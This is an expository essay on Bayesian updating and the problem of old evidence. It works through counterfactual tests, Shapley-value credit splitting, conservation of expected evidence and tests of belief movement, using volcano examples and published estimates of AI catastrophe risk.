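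There is less agreement about how large the revision should be. Suppose a second volcanologist checks the calculation about the ash layers, finds no mistake and starts from the same credence of 10% in the reservoir hypothesis. She has seen many models match old data by luck, so she thinks this one had a 40% chance of matching even if the hypothesis was false, while her colleague put that chance at 10%. Her credence rises to 14% and her colleague's rises to 40%. Neither has broken a rule of probability. To find out who is closer to the truth, they would have to look at how often models of this kind have matched the records of volcanoes that turned out to have no such reservoir.

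## Testing a revision against what was known earlier

Suppose a volcanologist raises her estimate after taking a new gas reading and finding a better way to interpret her old ash samples. She can learn how much each contributed by using the *counterfactual test*, which means asking what she would have believed with only one of them. Philosophers developed a version of this test to answer Glymour's problem of old evidence, which is that a fact everyone already knows can no longer change anyone's credence. They ask instead how much the fact would change the credence of someone who did not know it.

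### Taking a known fact away

Howson held this view for many years before he turned to objective Bayesianism. Sprenger (2015), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, traces it through Howson's papers from 1984 to 1991. Take everything a person knows, remove the old fact E, and write P* for the credences she would then have. E supports a hypothesis H if

P*(H | E) > P*(H)

and the size of the support depends on how far her odds on H would move if she learned E now.

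The method works well for coins. A gambler has seen a coin land heads 8 times in 10 tosses, and wonders whether it is fair or made to land heads 80% of the time. She can easily calculate that, beforehand, this result had a probability of about 30% with the trick coin and 4.4% with a fair one. The likelihood ratio is about 7 in favour of the trick coin, and the calculation is the same even though she already knows the result.

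Outside such cases, it is often unclear what P* is. Charles Chihara pointed out in 1987 that a fact may be connected to others. If a physicist deletes the statement that Mercury's perihelion shifts by more than Newton's theory can explain, she still knows the astronomical tables from which it follows, so she will recover it if she accepts the consequences of what she knows. She could delete the tables too, but then she has to decide what else to delete, and different choices may leave her with different credences.

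She might instead use the credence she had just before she learned the fact. Sprenger replies that there may have been no such moment, because her confidence in the fact may have grown gradually. Glymour had also objected that without the fact, people might never have thought of the hypothesis, so nobody would have had any credence in it. Sprenger concludes that P* is "rather indefinite" even where everyone agrees that the fact supports the theory, which makes it hard to tell whether the support is strong, weak or absent.

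David Christensen tried to avoid the difficulty by measuring support as P(H | E) − P(H | not E). This gives sensible answers for someone nearly certain of E, but for someone fully certain, the second term requires dividing by zero, so she must again imagine not knowing E.

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo accepts the method where a statistical model gives a probability to every possible result, but not for historical cases such as Mercury. Mayo (2017), in *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson*, also objects that if known data always count as though nobody had seen them, it no longer matters whether a researcher chose her hypothesis to fit them. In the comments, the statistician Bill Jefferys challenged Glymour's argument itself, saying that the probability of a fact means nothing until one states what information it is conditional on. Mayo replied that a subjective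 Bayesian cannot treat probability as a measure of her uncertainty and also give a known fact a probability below 1. Even if Jefferys's demand does not rescue the subjective theory, forecasters should follow it by writing down the information behind each estimate.

### Sprenger's combination of a known fact and a new calculation

Sprenger's solution combines Howson's approach with Garber's. As in Garber's account, the scientist learns that H accounts for E, a proposition Sprenger calls R. But the credences belong to an imagined scientist who understands the theories well, cannot see all their logical consequences and does not know the full record of observations. Sprenger compares this to reviewing a journal article, when scientists can already see the result but still ask how probable it would be if the hypothesis were true and if it were false.

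He proves that learning R raises the probability of H, for someone who already knows E, under three conditions:

1. If H is true and accounts for E, then E is certain.
2. If H is false, whether H would have accounted for E makes no difference to the probability of E, which is above zero.
3. If H is true but does not account for E, then E is not too probable. Its probability must be below the odds of R given H, divided by the odds of R given not-H.

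Sprenger defends the second condition with a story about a cancelled ski trip. Steven's employer has refused him leave, and he mentions that he would have bought a new jacket if he had been going. His friends learn nothing from this about whether he will buy one anyway. The third condition is often easier to meet than it looks. If R is equally likely whether H is true or false, the ratio of the odds is 1, and the condition requires only that E is less than certain.

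The volcanologist's reservoir hypothesis shows how the theorem works. Suppose the imagined scientist gives the hypothesis a credence of 10%, and thinks there is a 30% chance that such a reservoir would produce ash layers of a certain age pattern, whether or not the reservoir exists. If it exists and would produce the pattern, the pattern is certain to be there. Otherwise the pattern has a 20% chance of arising in some other way. Out of 1,000 equally likely cases:

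- The hypothesis is true in 100. The calculation succeeds in 30 of these, and all 30 have the pattern. It fails in 70, of which 14 have the pattern.
- The hypothesis is false in 900, of which 180 have the pattern. The calculation succeeds in 54 of those 180.

Someone who knows about the layers but has not done the calculation should give the hypothesis a probability of 44/224, or 19.6%. Once the calculation succeeds, 84 cases remain and the hypothesis is true in 30 of them, so her credence rises to 35.7%. Someone who did the calculation without knowing about the layers would stay at 10%. This partly answers Howson's complaint that a mathematical truth cannot confirm a theory about the physical world. On these figures, the mathematics supports the theory only when combined with the observed layers.

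Sprenger also proves a version of the result for explanations that make E very probable but not certain, and for proofs long enough that scientists slightly doubt them. Like Garber, he finds that a hypothesis built to fit a known fact gains no support from fitting it, because R was certain from the start. The more surprising R is, the more learning it raises credence in the hypothesis.

The theorem gives the direction of the change, but its size depends on probabilities that someone has to supply. If the pattern had a 60% rather than a 20% chance of arising in some other way, the same calculation would raise the credence only from 11.8% to 15.6%. Sprenger expects that scientists will often agree on such figures. Volcanologists might agree about a well-studied process, but there is less reason to expect agreement about a catastrophe that has never happened.

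### A procedure for dated estimates

A forecaster can avoid some of these difficulties by restoring all the information available on an earlier date instead of deleting one fact. A published estimate has a date, and many of the papers and measurements available then still exist. If she sets aside everything that became available later, along with whatever she inferred from it, Chihara's problem is much less serious. She also doesn't need to find the moment when she became convinced of something. Glymour's point still partly applies, because she might never have thought of the argument without the news. She can instead ask how she would have judged the argument if a colleague had shown it to her on the earlier date.

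The test then runs as follows:

1. Restate both estimates so that they concern the same event and the same period.
2. Fix the date of the old estimate and list the information behind it.
3. Sort the reasons for the change. A reason is an observation if it rests on a fact that nobody could readily have looked up on that date, and an argument if someone could have written it down then.
4. Estimate what the argument would have done to the old figure without the observations.
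5. Estimate what the observations would have done to it without the argument.
6. Put the four figures in a two-by-two table.

The old and new figures are on record, but the other two are counterfactual. A forecaster who wrote down her model can calculate them by running the old model with the new inputs and the new model with the old ones. If she relied on intuition, she has to imagine them, and hindsight bias (the tendency to overstate how much one knew beforehand) may distort the answer. A commenter on the online post *Problem of Old Evidence, the Paradox of Ignorance and Shapley Values* suggested using language models trained only on texts up to a given date. Researchers could then show a model the later facts in any order, which they can't do with people because people don't reliably forget. Another commenter doubted that anyone could keep later information from leaking in.

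Suppose the volcanologist put the chance of an eruption this century at 1% in January and at 5% in December. In between, she got a gas reading with a likelihood ratio of 2 and found an argument about her old ash samples that multiplies the odds by 2.6. Her January odds were 1 to 99. The reading alone would make them 2 to 99, the argument alone 2.6 to 99, and the two together 5.2 to 99.

| | Without the argument | With the argument |
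|---|---|---|
| Without the gas reading | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| With the gas reading | 2.0% | 5.0% |

### Why the shares depend on the order

If she counts the gas reading first, it raises her estimate from 1.0% to 2.0%, which is 1.0 percentage point and a quarter of the total increase. If she counts it after the argument, it raises the estimate from 2.6% to 5.0%, which is 2.4 points and three-fifths of the increase. Doubling small odds adds more points when the odds are higher to begin with, so whichever item she counts second looks bigger. Without making an arithmetic error, she could choose the order that makes her seem more responsive to evidence or more insightful.

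Working in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, removes the problem here because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and the order of addition makes no difference. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69 and that of 2.6 is 0.96, so the reading supplies 0.69 of the total 1.65, or about 42%, in either order. This works only because the reading has the same likelihood ratio with or without the argument.

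Percentage points still matter to a city deciding how much to spend on evacuation routes, because the expected loss is proportional to the probability. One way to divide the points is the *Shapley value*, which game theorists use to share out what a group of players earns together. Each player gets the average of what they add on joining, taken over every possible order of joining. Two items have only two orders, while five would have 120. Here the gas reading gets the average of 1.0 and 2.4, or 1.7 points, and the argument gets 2.3.

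*Problem of Old Evidence, the Paradox of Ignorance and Shapley Values* proposes the same average as a measure of how much each known fact contributes to a belief. It starts from a puzzle that the AI researcher Paul Christiano raised. A weak reasoner who is surprised by each confirmed case of a general rule becomes more confident in the rule, while a stronger one who could already deduce those cases gains no confidence from them. Averaging over the orders in which the facts could be learned gives a fact the same credit regardless of when someone learned it. One person who replied to the post found its treatment of the puzzle unconvincing as an answer to the problem of old evidence. The average certainly does not solve part of that problem, since it divides up credences that someone must already have supplied.

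Skyrms's remedy can also disagree with other reasonable measures. In Eells's example, learning fact A raises a person's credence in a theory from 50% to 70% if she doesn't yet know fact B, but lowers it from 90% to 80% if she does. Under Skyrms's remedy, A therefore counts against the theory. The Shapley value is the average of the 20-point gain and the 10-point loss, so A counts 5 points in the theory's favour. If the changes are measured in log-odds, the average is almost zero. A forecaster who reports only one of these measures hides that A's effect depends on what else she knows.

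The same difficulty arises when an argument makes an observation relevant. In the example of the ash layers and the reservoir, on the figures above, the layers alone multiply the odds on the hypothesis by 2.2, the calculation alone leaves them unchanged, and the two together multiply them by 5. Even in log-odds, the calculation accounts for none of the change if it comes first and about half if it comes second.

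In the extreme case, neither the observation nor the argument changes the estimate by itself. Suppose the gas from a hot spring changes slightly, and the volcanologist sees no significance in it until she works out that rising magma would cause such a change. Her estimate stays at 1% with the observation or the argument alone and rises to 5% with both. Whichever she counts second gets all 4 points. The Shapley value gives each of them 2, but it splits the credit equally for any pair that has an effect only in combination, so she learns nothing about this pair from the equal split. She would do better to report that the observation and the argument jointly added 4 points.

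### A published revision from 3.38% to 17.42%

In June 2025 Liam Robins, then a mathematics student at George Washington University, put the chance that advanced AI would doom humanity at 3.38%. In August 2026 he raised it to 17.42%. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) gives the old and new probability for each step of his reasoning. He attributes most of the increase to a change in his method and a modest part to new evidence.

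He first calculates what he calls his inside view from his own probabilities for a list of claims that would make doom less likely. One of these claims is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can outperform people at intellectual work in general, is not coming soon. The inside view rose from 37.5% to 42.2% over the year. He then adjusts it for other people's opinions and other general considerations.

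His old adjustment multiplied the inside view by three factors, which he discussed in a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira. According to the transcript published by Shapira, in *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, they were 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, 0.2 because superforecasters thought the risk very low, and 0.6 because AI developers and senior officials seemed unworried. (Superforecasters are people with top records in scored tournaments of short-range forecasting.) The product is 0.09, and 9% of 37.5% is 3.38%. The new adjustment drops the first and last factors. It takes a weighted average, with 40% of the weight on his inside view and 60% on the superforecasters' median of 0.88% for an AI catastrophe by 2050:

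0.4 × 42.22% + 0.6 × 0.88% = 17.42%

Both methods are explicit, so one can calculate the two missing figures without guessing at his state of mind.

| | Old inside view (37.5%) | New inside view (42.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| New method | 15.5% | 17.4% |

If the method changes first, it accounts for about 12 of the 14 points, and the new inside view accounts for 1.9. If the inside view changes first, the method accounts for 13.6 points and the new inside view for 0.4. Averaging the two orders gives Shapley values of about 12.9 and 1.2 points. In log-odds, the new inside view contributes 7% or 8% of the increase, depending on the order. Robins is therefore right that most of the increase came from his method. The table holds the superforecasters' figure at 0.88% throughout, but using the 0.12% he had cited in 2025 would make little difference, since the new method applied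 to the old inside view would still give 15.1%.

The old method also contained an arithmetic mistake. Robins called his three numbers Bayes factors, another name for likelihood ratios, but he multiplied them by the probability instead of the odds. A probability of 37.5% corresponds to odds of 0.6. Multiplying these odds by 0.09 gives 0.054, or a probability of 5.1%. If he had combined the same judgements correctly, his first estimate would have been about one and a half times as high.

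Robins's choice of method also determines how much news can change his overall estimate. The estimate moves by 9% of any change in the inside view under the old method, and by 40% under the new one. Around the time of his first article, Robins read a paper by the AI company Anthropic on misaligned behaviour in AI models, and lowered his probability that AI would by default be aligned with human interests from 40% to 15%. By his own formula, this raised his inside view from about 31% to 37.5%, but his overall estimate rose only from 2.8% to 3.4%. Under the new method, it would have risen from 12.8% to 15.5%.

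The new inside view is itself a mixture. Robins changed three probabilities over the year:

- He lowered the chance that AGI is not coming soon from 15% to 5%, citing a year of rapid progress.
- He lowered the chance that intelligence brings moral goodness from 30% to 15%.
- He raised the chance that people could identify and stop a misaligned AGI from 20% to 30%, because recent incidents had served as warnings.

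In a reconstruction of his formula that reproduces both published totals, the first change alone would have raised the inside view from 37.5% to 42.0%, as would the second, while the third would have lowered it to 34.1%. The net rise of under 5 points understates the total response because the changes partly cancelled out. Not all of the rise came from news, since Robins attributes the change about morality partly to the recent conduct of AI systems and partly to a shift in his own "vibes" about whether objective moral truths exist.

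Only one part of the change of method, the removal of the historical factor, was clearly driven by arguments. Robins now thinks that religious prophecies are the wrong comparison for warnings from leading scientists, and that nobody would be alive to record an earlier human extinction. He could have made both points in 2025. Removing this factor alone would have raised his first estimate from 3.4% to 4.5%.

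He gives two reasons for dropping the factor for the developers and officials, and either could be enough. He says he was naive to defer to them, and that many of them have since spoken out, including more than 1,300 employees of AI companies who signed a statement in July 2026. If either reason alone would have led him to drop the factor, whichever one we count first gets all the credit. This is the reverse of the hot spring example, where the item that came second got all the credit.

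The lower weight on superforecasters matters most. Robins says he gave them 80% in 2025, which matches the old factor of 0.2 if their estimate is treated as zero. With the weight still at 80%, the new method would turn the old inside view into 8.2% instead of 15.5%. One of his reasons for lowering the weight, that superforecasters earn their reputation on near-term questions, was already available when he made the 2025 estimate. Another arose afterwards, when AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. Some of the 12 points that the table assigns to method therefore reflect new evidence about the forecasters.

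Robins's debate with Shapira suggests that he may not have needed this evidence. There he changed his factors to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7, which raised his estimate from 3% to 8%. The new factor of 0.4 gave his own view a 40% share, the same as in the 2026 method. Shapira had told him that another respected forecasting group put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 32%, and that many low estimates might predate ChatGPT. The group's estimate was new to Robins but had been public for about two years, so learning of it corrected an omission.

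The 2026 article skips this step and measures the change from 3.38%. The increase from the debate is 9 points instead of 14, and the new inside view accounts for 1.1 to 1.9 of those 9 points.

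## What a sequence of revisions reveals

Robins explained each change between his two estimates. Most forecasters give a series of numbers with few explanations, so readers have to judge the reasoning from the numbers. Probability theory limits how a rational forecaster can expect her estimate to move, but it allows an estimate to rise year after year. Such a rise can look suspicious, as if she should have foreseen it and raised her estimate at once.

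### Today's estimate as an average of tomorrow's

Suppose a forecaster will learn tomorrow whether E happened. A hypothesis H can be true with E or true without it, so:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

If she conditionalizes, P(H | E) is the credence she will have tomorrow if E happened, and P(H | not E) is the credence she will have if it didn't. The right-hand side is therefore the average of her possible credences tomorrow, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Today's credence must equal that average, a rule called *conservation of expected evidence*. The wiki entry *Conservation of Expected Evidence* lists other names for it, including the law of iterated expectations.

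The geologist with the quiet fault started at 0.1%. Her survey had about a 5% chance of finding cracks, which would raise her estimate to about 1%, and a 95% chance of finding none, which would lower it to 0.053%. The weighted average is 0.1%. She could be fairly sure her estimate was about to fall, but she had no reason to lower it in advance, because the possible rise, though unlikely, was large enough to offset the likely fall.

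Under the rule, a person can sometimes predict the direction of her next revision, though people often misread it as saying she can't. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives an example in a 2023 essay about changing one's mind on AI risk. Someone about to open the newspaper is 99% sure that Donald Trump has won an election. She should be 99% sure that her credence will rise to 100%. She can't move there early, because there is a 1% chance that it will drop to zero.

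Predictable drift is normal when a question has a deadline, as *Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) explains. For example, the householder's 9.6% chance of a flood within ten years falls to 8.6% after a year without one. She was 99% sure at the start that her estimate would fall this way, but the 1% chance of a flood, which would raise the estimate to 100%, balances the likely small fall.

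Lewis argues that the pattern extends well beyond deadlines. In January 2022, forecasters made Emmanuel Macron a 60% favourite to win re-election as French president. Anyone who agreed should have thought that the next relevant news would probably favour him. Lewis supposes that good news would raise the estimate to 63% and bad news would lower it to 54%. For these figures to average 60%, good news must be twice as likely as bad. A rational forecaster's estimate is then most likely to go through a run of small rises.

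The rule also applies to some arguments. Before the volcanologist calculated whether her reservoir would produce the known ash layers, she estimated a 15% chance of a match, which would raise her credence in the reservoir from 10% to 40%, and an 85% chance of a failure, which would lower it to 4.7%. Weighted by their chances, these two credences average to 10%. She could apply the rule because she knew what the calculation might show. The rule is much less useful for a hypothesis she has never thought of, since she has no credence in it to average.

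### The chance that an estimate will grow tenfold

Conservation of expected evidence limits large rises. Suppose a forecaster's credence is p, and she thinks there is a probability q that it will later be at least x times as large. Credences are never negative, so her expected later credence is at least q × xp. It must also equal p. Therefore q × xp ≤ p, and:

q ≤ 1/x

The same limit applies to the chance that her credence will *ever* grow x-fold. Suppose she stops revising it the first time it reaches xp or more. Her expected later credence is still p, because keeping a figure unchanged doesn't alter its average. The probability that she stops is therefore at most 1/x.

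Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% must think she has at most a 50% chance of ever raising her estimate to 0.2%, at most a 10% chance of raising it to 1%, and at most a 1% chance of raising it to 10%. The true chances will often be lower. The geologist's estimate, for example, had about a 5% chance of growing tenfold, when the limit was 10%.

The limit is hard to meet for people who keep their estimates low while waiting for a particular sign. Carlsmith imagines a sceptic who gives AI catastrophe less than a 0.1% chance because no leading scientific journal has published the argument for it. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that such a paper will appear, and that it would raise her estimate above 1%, that possibility alone should already put her estimate above 0.1%. The same reasoning applies to pessimists. Someone 99.99% sure of doom gives survival a 0.01% chance, so she can think it at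 most 1% likely that she will ever raise that estimate to 1%.

The limit is sharper for a single observation. The probability that H is true and E happens cannot exceed P(H), so P(H | E) can be at most P(H) / P(E). If a forecaster was 80% sure she would see something, seeing it can multiply her estimate by no more than 1.25. A larger jump must come from something else, such as unexpected details in what she saw, other news that arrived with it, or an argument she had not considered.

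### Carlsmith on predictable worry

Carlsmith applies these limits to people who were not worried about AI but became much more worried after seeing an impressive new model. The change makes sense if they had not expected such rapid progress, but many of them had.

He illustrates the mistake with GPT-6, then a hypothetical future model. Someone is 80% sure that it will be "scary smart". If it is, she would put the chance of doom at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Her estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But GPT-6 seems remote and abstract, so when she tries to imagine how worried she would be, she says 20% instead of 50%. This gives her an estimate of 18%. When the frightening model arrives, she jumps to 50%, although by her own figures she should have gone only to 20%. Another person could profit from this inconsistency. Suppose a ticket pays $100 in the event of doom. She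 now thinks it would be worth $20 if GPT-6 is scary smart, so she would agree to sell it for $30 in that case. When the sale goes through, she thinks the ticket is worth $50.

Carlsmith believes he made this mistake himself. In a 2021 report, he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build sufficiently advanced AI systems by then at 65%. Dividing 5 by 65 gives 7.7%, which implied that he would be about 92% sure of safety once such systems existed. Soon after releasing the report, he realized he expected to be considerably more frightened than that if he faced machines that could outdo people at science, strategy and persuasion, and he more than doubled his 5% estimate.

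By the 1/x rule, he should have thought in 2021 that this change was less than 50% likely. He asks whether he had received enough worrying evidence since then to justify it, and says that perhaps he had, or perhaps he "was just wrong". By his own figures, if he had become certain that advanced AI was coming and had learned nothing else, his estimate would have risen from 5% to 7.7%. To pass 10%, he also had to change his mind about how dangerous such systems would be. The division that made him doubt his figure used only two numbers from his own report, so by the counterfactual test he could have done that part of his reasoning on the day he published it.

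Carlsmith calls catching such mistakes "noticing your non-confusion", a name a friend suggested. A person notices confusion when an event contradicts her beliefs, and non-confusion when she realises that an event that shakes her is one she would have predicted if asked. In April 2023, Carlsmith read a paper about a simulated town in which 25 artificial agents organised a Valentine's Day party, and he became more inclined to think that he lived in a simulation. But a year earlier he would have thought it very likely that he would one day see something of the kind, and a friend had told him as much. The paper therefore gave him little new evidence, and mainly made him feel the force of an argument he already knew.

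This advice assumes that the later reaction is better than the earlier one, which Carlsmith calls a judgement call. A person with a phobia of flying knows that she will think a crash much more likely once she is on the plane, but she shouldn't raise her estimate now because of that. Her calmer judgement from a distance may be the better one. However, Carlsmith's future self will have more information, and some things are hard to grasp from afar. He trusts a soldier to know what a casualty means, even if a journalist has the accurate count. He also insists that anyone who would defer to her future self's fear should do the same when she expects to be calmer. People sometimes find a long-feared advance, such as a computer beating them at chess, less alarming when it comes.

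Carlsmith thinks that evidence will usually move a person towards the truth, so someone who thinks doom unlikely should usually expect to worry less over time. But he describes an exception, which he credits to the researcher Katja Grace. A woman in a boat is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead, and any waterfall there has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her, so her chance of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, she will see a sign confirming this after one mile. She is therefore 80% sure that in a mile she will see no sign and raise her estimate to 10%, even though she thinks she will probably survive. A person who thinks advanced AI is likely, and probably but not certainly safe, may be in the same position. She can expect to become more worried as the technology approaches and less worried after it proves harmless.

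The example works only if she can't hear how big the waterfall is until she is close. It also allows only a small rise in her estimated chance of dying. If her estimate jumps to 50% when she passes the place where the sign should have been, the missing sign can't explain the jump.

Carlsmith warns against using the arithmetic to score points. Someone asked for the probability that the next president will be a potato might say one in 10^50, then one in 10^40 a second later. By the 1/x rule she has done something almost impossible, but this only shows that she made up the first number. Similarly, a person who once put AI catastrophe at 0.00002%, and now finds 20% more reasonable, shouldn't resist the new figure because the old one implied at most a one-in-a-million chance of ever reaching it. Carlsmith advises saying "oops" and adopting the better figure. The limit shows that the old and new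 estimates fit together badly, but not which one is wrong.

### Comparing movement with the loss of uncertainty

A forecaster's whole record contains more information than her first and last estimates alone. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) turned conservation of expected evidence into a statistical test that doesn't require knowing what the forecaster saw. The test is based on the idea that someone who keeps changing her mind should, on average, be growing more certain.

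They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a credence of 50%, 0.09 at 10% or 90%, and zero at certainty. They measure movement by squaring each change in the credence and adding the squares. For one revision from p to p′, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is:

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

The forecaster knows p today, so 2p − 1 is a fixed number. The expected value of p′ is p, so the right-hand side has an expected value of zero. The same is true of every later revision, so over any period her expected movement equals her expected reduction in uncertainty. If the question is eventually settled, her uncertainty falls to zero, so her expected total movement equals her initial uncertainty, p(1 − p).

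Someone who bets that two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads starts at 25%, so her uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, which happens half the time, she drops to zero and her movement is 1/16. If it is heads, she rises to 50% and then goes to either 100% or zero, for a total movement of 5/16. The average is 3/16, which matches her initial uncertainty, as it should. The changes must be squared because a rational estimate can rise and fall in tiny steps whose unsquared sizes add up to any total.

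Too much movement suggests overreaction to news or neglect of what one already knew. Too little suggests underreaction, or a habit of reading new evidence as support for one's present view. Augenblick and Rabin looked for both in three sets of data:

| | Questions or games | Movement relative to reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 3,408 volunteer forecasters, 2011–2014 | 291 geopolitical questions | 1.20 |
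| Algorithm on the baseball site Fangraphs | 11,753 games | 0.93 |
| Prices on the betting exchange Betfair | 286,257 sporting events | 1.05 |

The volunteers' estimates moved 20% more than their gain in certainty justified. Random slips in reporting are an unlikely explanation, since their standard deviation would have to be about 13 percentage points for credences near 50%. The excess was also a personal trait. Among forecasters who made more than the average number of estimates, a person's excess in the first half of the year was correlated at 0.71 with their excess in the second half. For Betfair prices, the ratio of movement to gain in certainty was close to the ideal of 1, and closer still, at 1.01, once Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades.

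These results rest on hundreds of thousands of revisions. The test has little power when applied to one person's forecast of a distant event, partly because the movements are so small. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their main test only when total movement in the data is at least 3. Robins's rise from 3.38% to 17.42% contributes 0.02, so reaching 3 would take about 150 revisions of that size. A rational forecaster could also make such a rise, since by the 1/x rule someone at 3.38% can have up to a 19% chance of reaching 17.42%. The record also lacks its last step, to 0% or 100%, because the question has not been settled.

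A smooth drift is even harder to fault. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe before the election. An observer who gives him a 50% chance with 100 days left will raise her estimate slightly after each quiet day. If he wins, her total movement is about 0.003, compared with an expected 0.25. She has still reasoned perfectly, and she had a 50% chance of producing exactly this record. The average is still 0.25 because a gaffe would have caused a sudden fall.

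The test also rarely detects a poor starting estimate, which is often what people use arguments about long-run risk to correct. Augenblick and Rabin simulated a forecaster who started with a credence of 60% when 50% was right, then responded correctly to everything afterwards. With 100 such forecasts, their test detected the error 6% of the time, barely above its 5% false-alarm rate. Checking whether her average revision was zero detected it 52% of the time with 100 forecasts, but only 11% with ten.

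Lewis prefers to check calibration, but this also requires many settled questions and can miss faults that the movement test finds. Augenblick and Rabin point out that someone who bases every estimate on only the latest news can be well calibrated while changing her mind far too often.

Frequent small revisions are not a fault in themselves. *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* argues that changing an estimate of AI catastrophe by one percentage point in most weeks can be rational, although it doesn't advise people to aim for this. The arithmetic supports this for middling estimates. Each one-point change adds 0.0001 to movement, the sum of squared changes, so a forecaster who starts at 50% could make 2,500 of them before reaching her expected total, compared with only ten for one who starts at 0.1%.

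### Whether to "update all the way"

Some people advise a forecaster whose estimate keeps rising to update faster. In a Facebook post that Lewis quotes, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" that he had taken six years earlier. Carlsmith cites a tweet in which Connor Leahy, who is also prominent in debates about AI risk, told people to "just update all the way". The advice is right for someone who had one definite reason for doubt and has seen it disproved. For example, a forecaster who thought AI was harmless only because machines would never master language shouldn't give up that view gradually once they have.

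But an outsider can rarely tell that this is the situation. The online essay *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* imagines someone who expects either an AI catastrophe or the discovery, at some unpredictable time, of a way to make AI safe. Each year without the discovery slightly raises her estimate of the risk, and the discovery would sharply lower it. She is right to raise her estimate gradually, because jumping to the end of the trend would ignore the chance that the discovery is still to come.

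A commenter on the essay suggested that a forecaster whose estimates show a steady trend may have already moved too far. If neither the passage of time nor a flow of new information explains the trend, she has probably made some mistake. She may be counting the same information repeatedly, as Ana would if she treated Ben's reaction to the ash study as new evidence. In that case, the forecaster should move her estimate back.

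Suppose the volcanologist starts at 1% and multiplies her odds by 1.5 on each of ten occasions, which brings her estimate to 37%. If she was responding each time to a different colleague's reaction to the same study, and that study had a likelihood ratio of 10, the right figure is about 9%. The right figure is 99.8% if she was responding to ten independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 3 that she treated as 1.5. Her published estimates would be the same in both cases. To find out whether to raise or lower her estimate, she has to list what prompted each revision and trace it to its source.

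In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. A forecaster may therefore have raised an estimate too much in response to a series of minor news items, or changed it too little after a few major findings.

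The crowd's later move to a forecaster's position also does not prove that she was right to take it early. Lewis imagines ten questions on which the consensus is 90% and that is the right estimate. An overconfident forecaster says 99% on all of them. Nine of the events happen, and as they approach, the consensus rises towards her figure. Her one large miss still gives her a worse Brier score (a measure of forecasting error on which lower is better) than the consensus, 0.196 against 0.180, even though she appeared to be ahead of everyone on nine of the ten questions.

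### Arguments a forecaster has yet to absorb

A forecaster can sometimes notice that she is neglecting an argument before her estimates show a trend. If she puts a risk at 3% today but expects, on average, to put it at 10% in five years, she should revise one of those figures unless she distrusts her future judgement. Carlsmith's division of 5% by 65% similarly exposed a consequence of his numbers that he didn't believe.

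A forecaster need not raise her estimate just because she has heard of an alarming book she hasn't read. Suppose she puts the risk at 2% and thinks there is a 25% chance that the book will persuade her to say 5%. If she otherwise expects to find its case weaker than its reputation and drop to 1%, her current estimate already accounts for both possibilities, because 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%. She does have a problem if she can imagine the book raising her estimate but not lowering it.

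If arguments lead a forecaster to raise her estimate many times in a row, that is some evidence that her first estimate was too low, or that it left too little room for possibilities she hadn't considered. The evidence is weak if the arguments share a premise, or if they came from friends who were already worried and passed on only what worried them.

A steady record of estimates doesn't show that a forecaster has thought everything through. Augenblick and Rabin note that someone who overlooks a piece of evidence can still pass their test, because her estimates match those of a rational person who never received it. The same is true of an argument she has never heard. If her estimate stays at 0.1% for twenty years, she may have weighed every objection or never have heard any.

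## Errors peculiar to rare and distant outcomes

When an event is rare, its absence is weak evidence for a forecast. A forecaster who has kept her estimate at 0.1% through twenty years without a catastrophe may be tempted to count each year as a success, although a quiet year would be very likely even if the danger were ten times what she thinks.

### What quiet years teach

Suppose a volcanologist thinks her volcano is equally likely to have a hazard rate of 1% or 0.1% a year. Fifty years then pass without an eruption. The chance of that is 0.99^50, or 60.5%, at the higher rate and 0.999^50, or 95.1%, at the lower one. The likelihood ratio is 1.57, so her credence in the lower rate rises from 50% to only 61%. She would need about 325 quiet years to reach 95%. If she were choosing between hazard rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 a year, fifty quiet years would raise her credence in the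 lower rate from 50% to only 50.1%.

She would learn much more from an eruption, because one is ten times as likely in any given year at the higher rate. A single eruption would raise her credence in that rate from 50% to 91%.

Her published estimate may fall a good deal further than this learning justifies. If it covers a fixed period of a hundred years, half of that period has gone, which lowers the figure by itself. A two-by-two table separates the two effects:

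| | Before learning from the quiet years | After learning from them |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an eruption in a hundred years | 36.5% | 30.5% |
| Chance of an eruption in fifty years | 22.2% | 18.3% |

Her stated figure falls from 36.5% to 18.3%. The shorter period accounts for 12 to 14 of those 18 points, depending on which effect she counts first. She can avoid misleading readers by also giving the chance for the *next* hundred years, which has fallen only to 30.5%.

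A very long record without a catastrophe can be strong evidence that the risk is low. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the survival of our species to put an upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years. If the natural extinction hazard were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million. If it were 1 in 100 million a year, survival would be nearly certain. Our survival is therefore about a million times more likely under the lower figure. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues left out human-made dangers, such as nuclear weapons, because our ancestors did not face them.

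### The anthropic shadow

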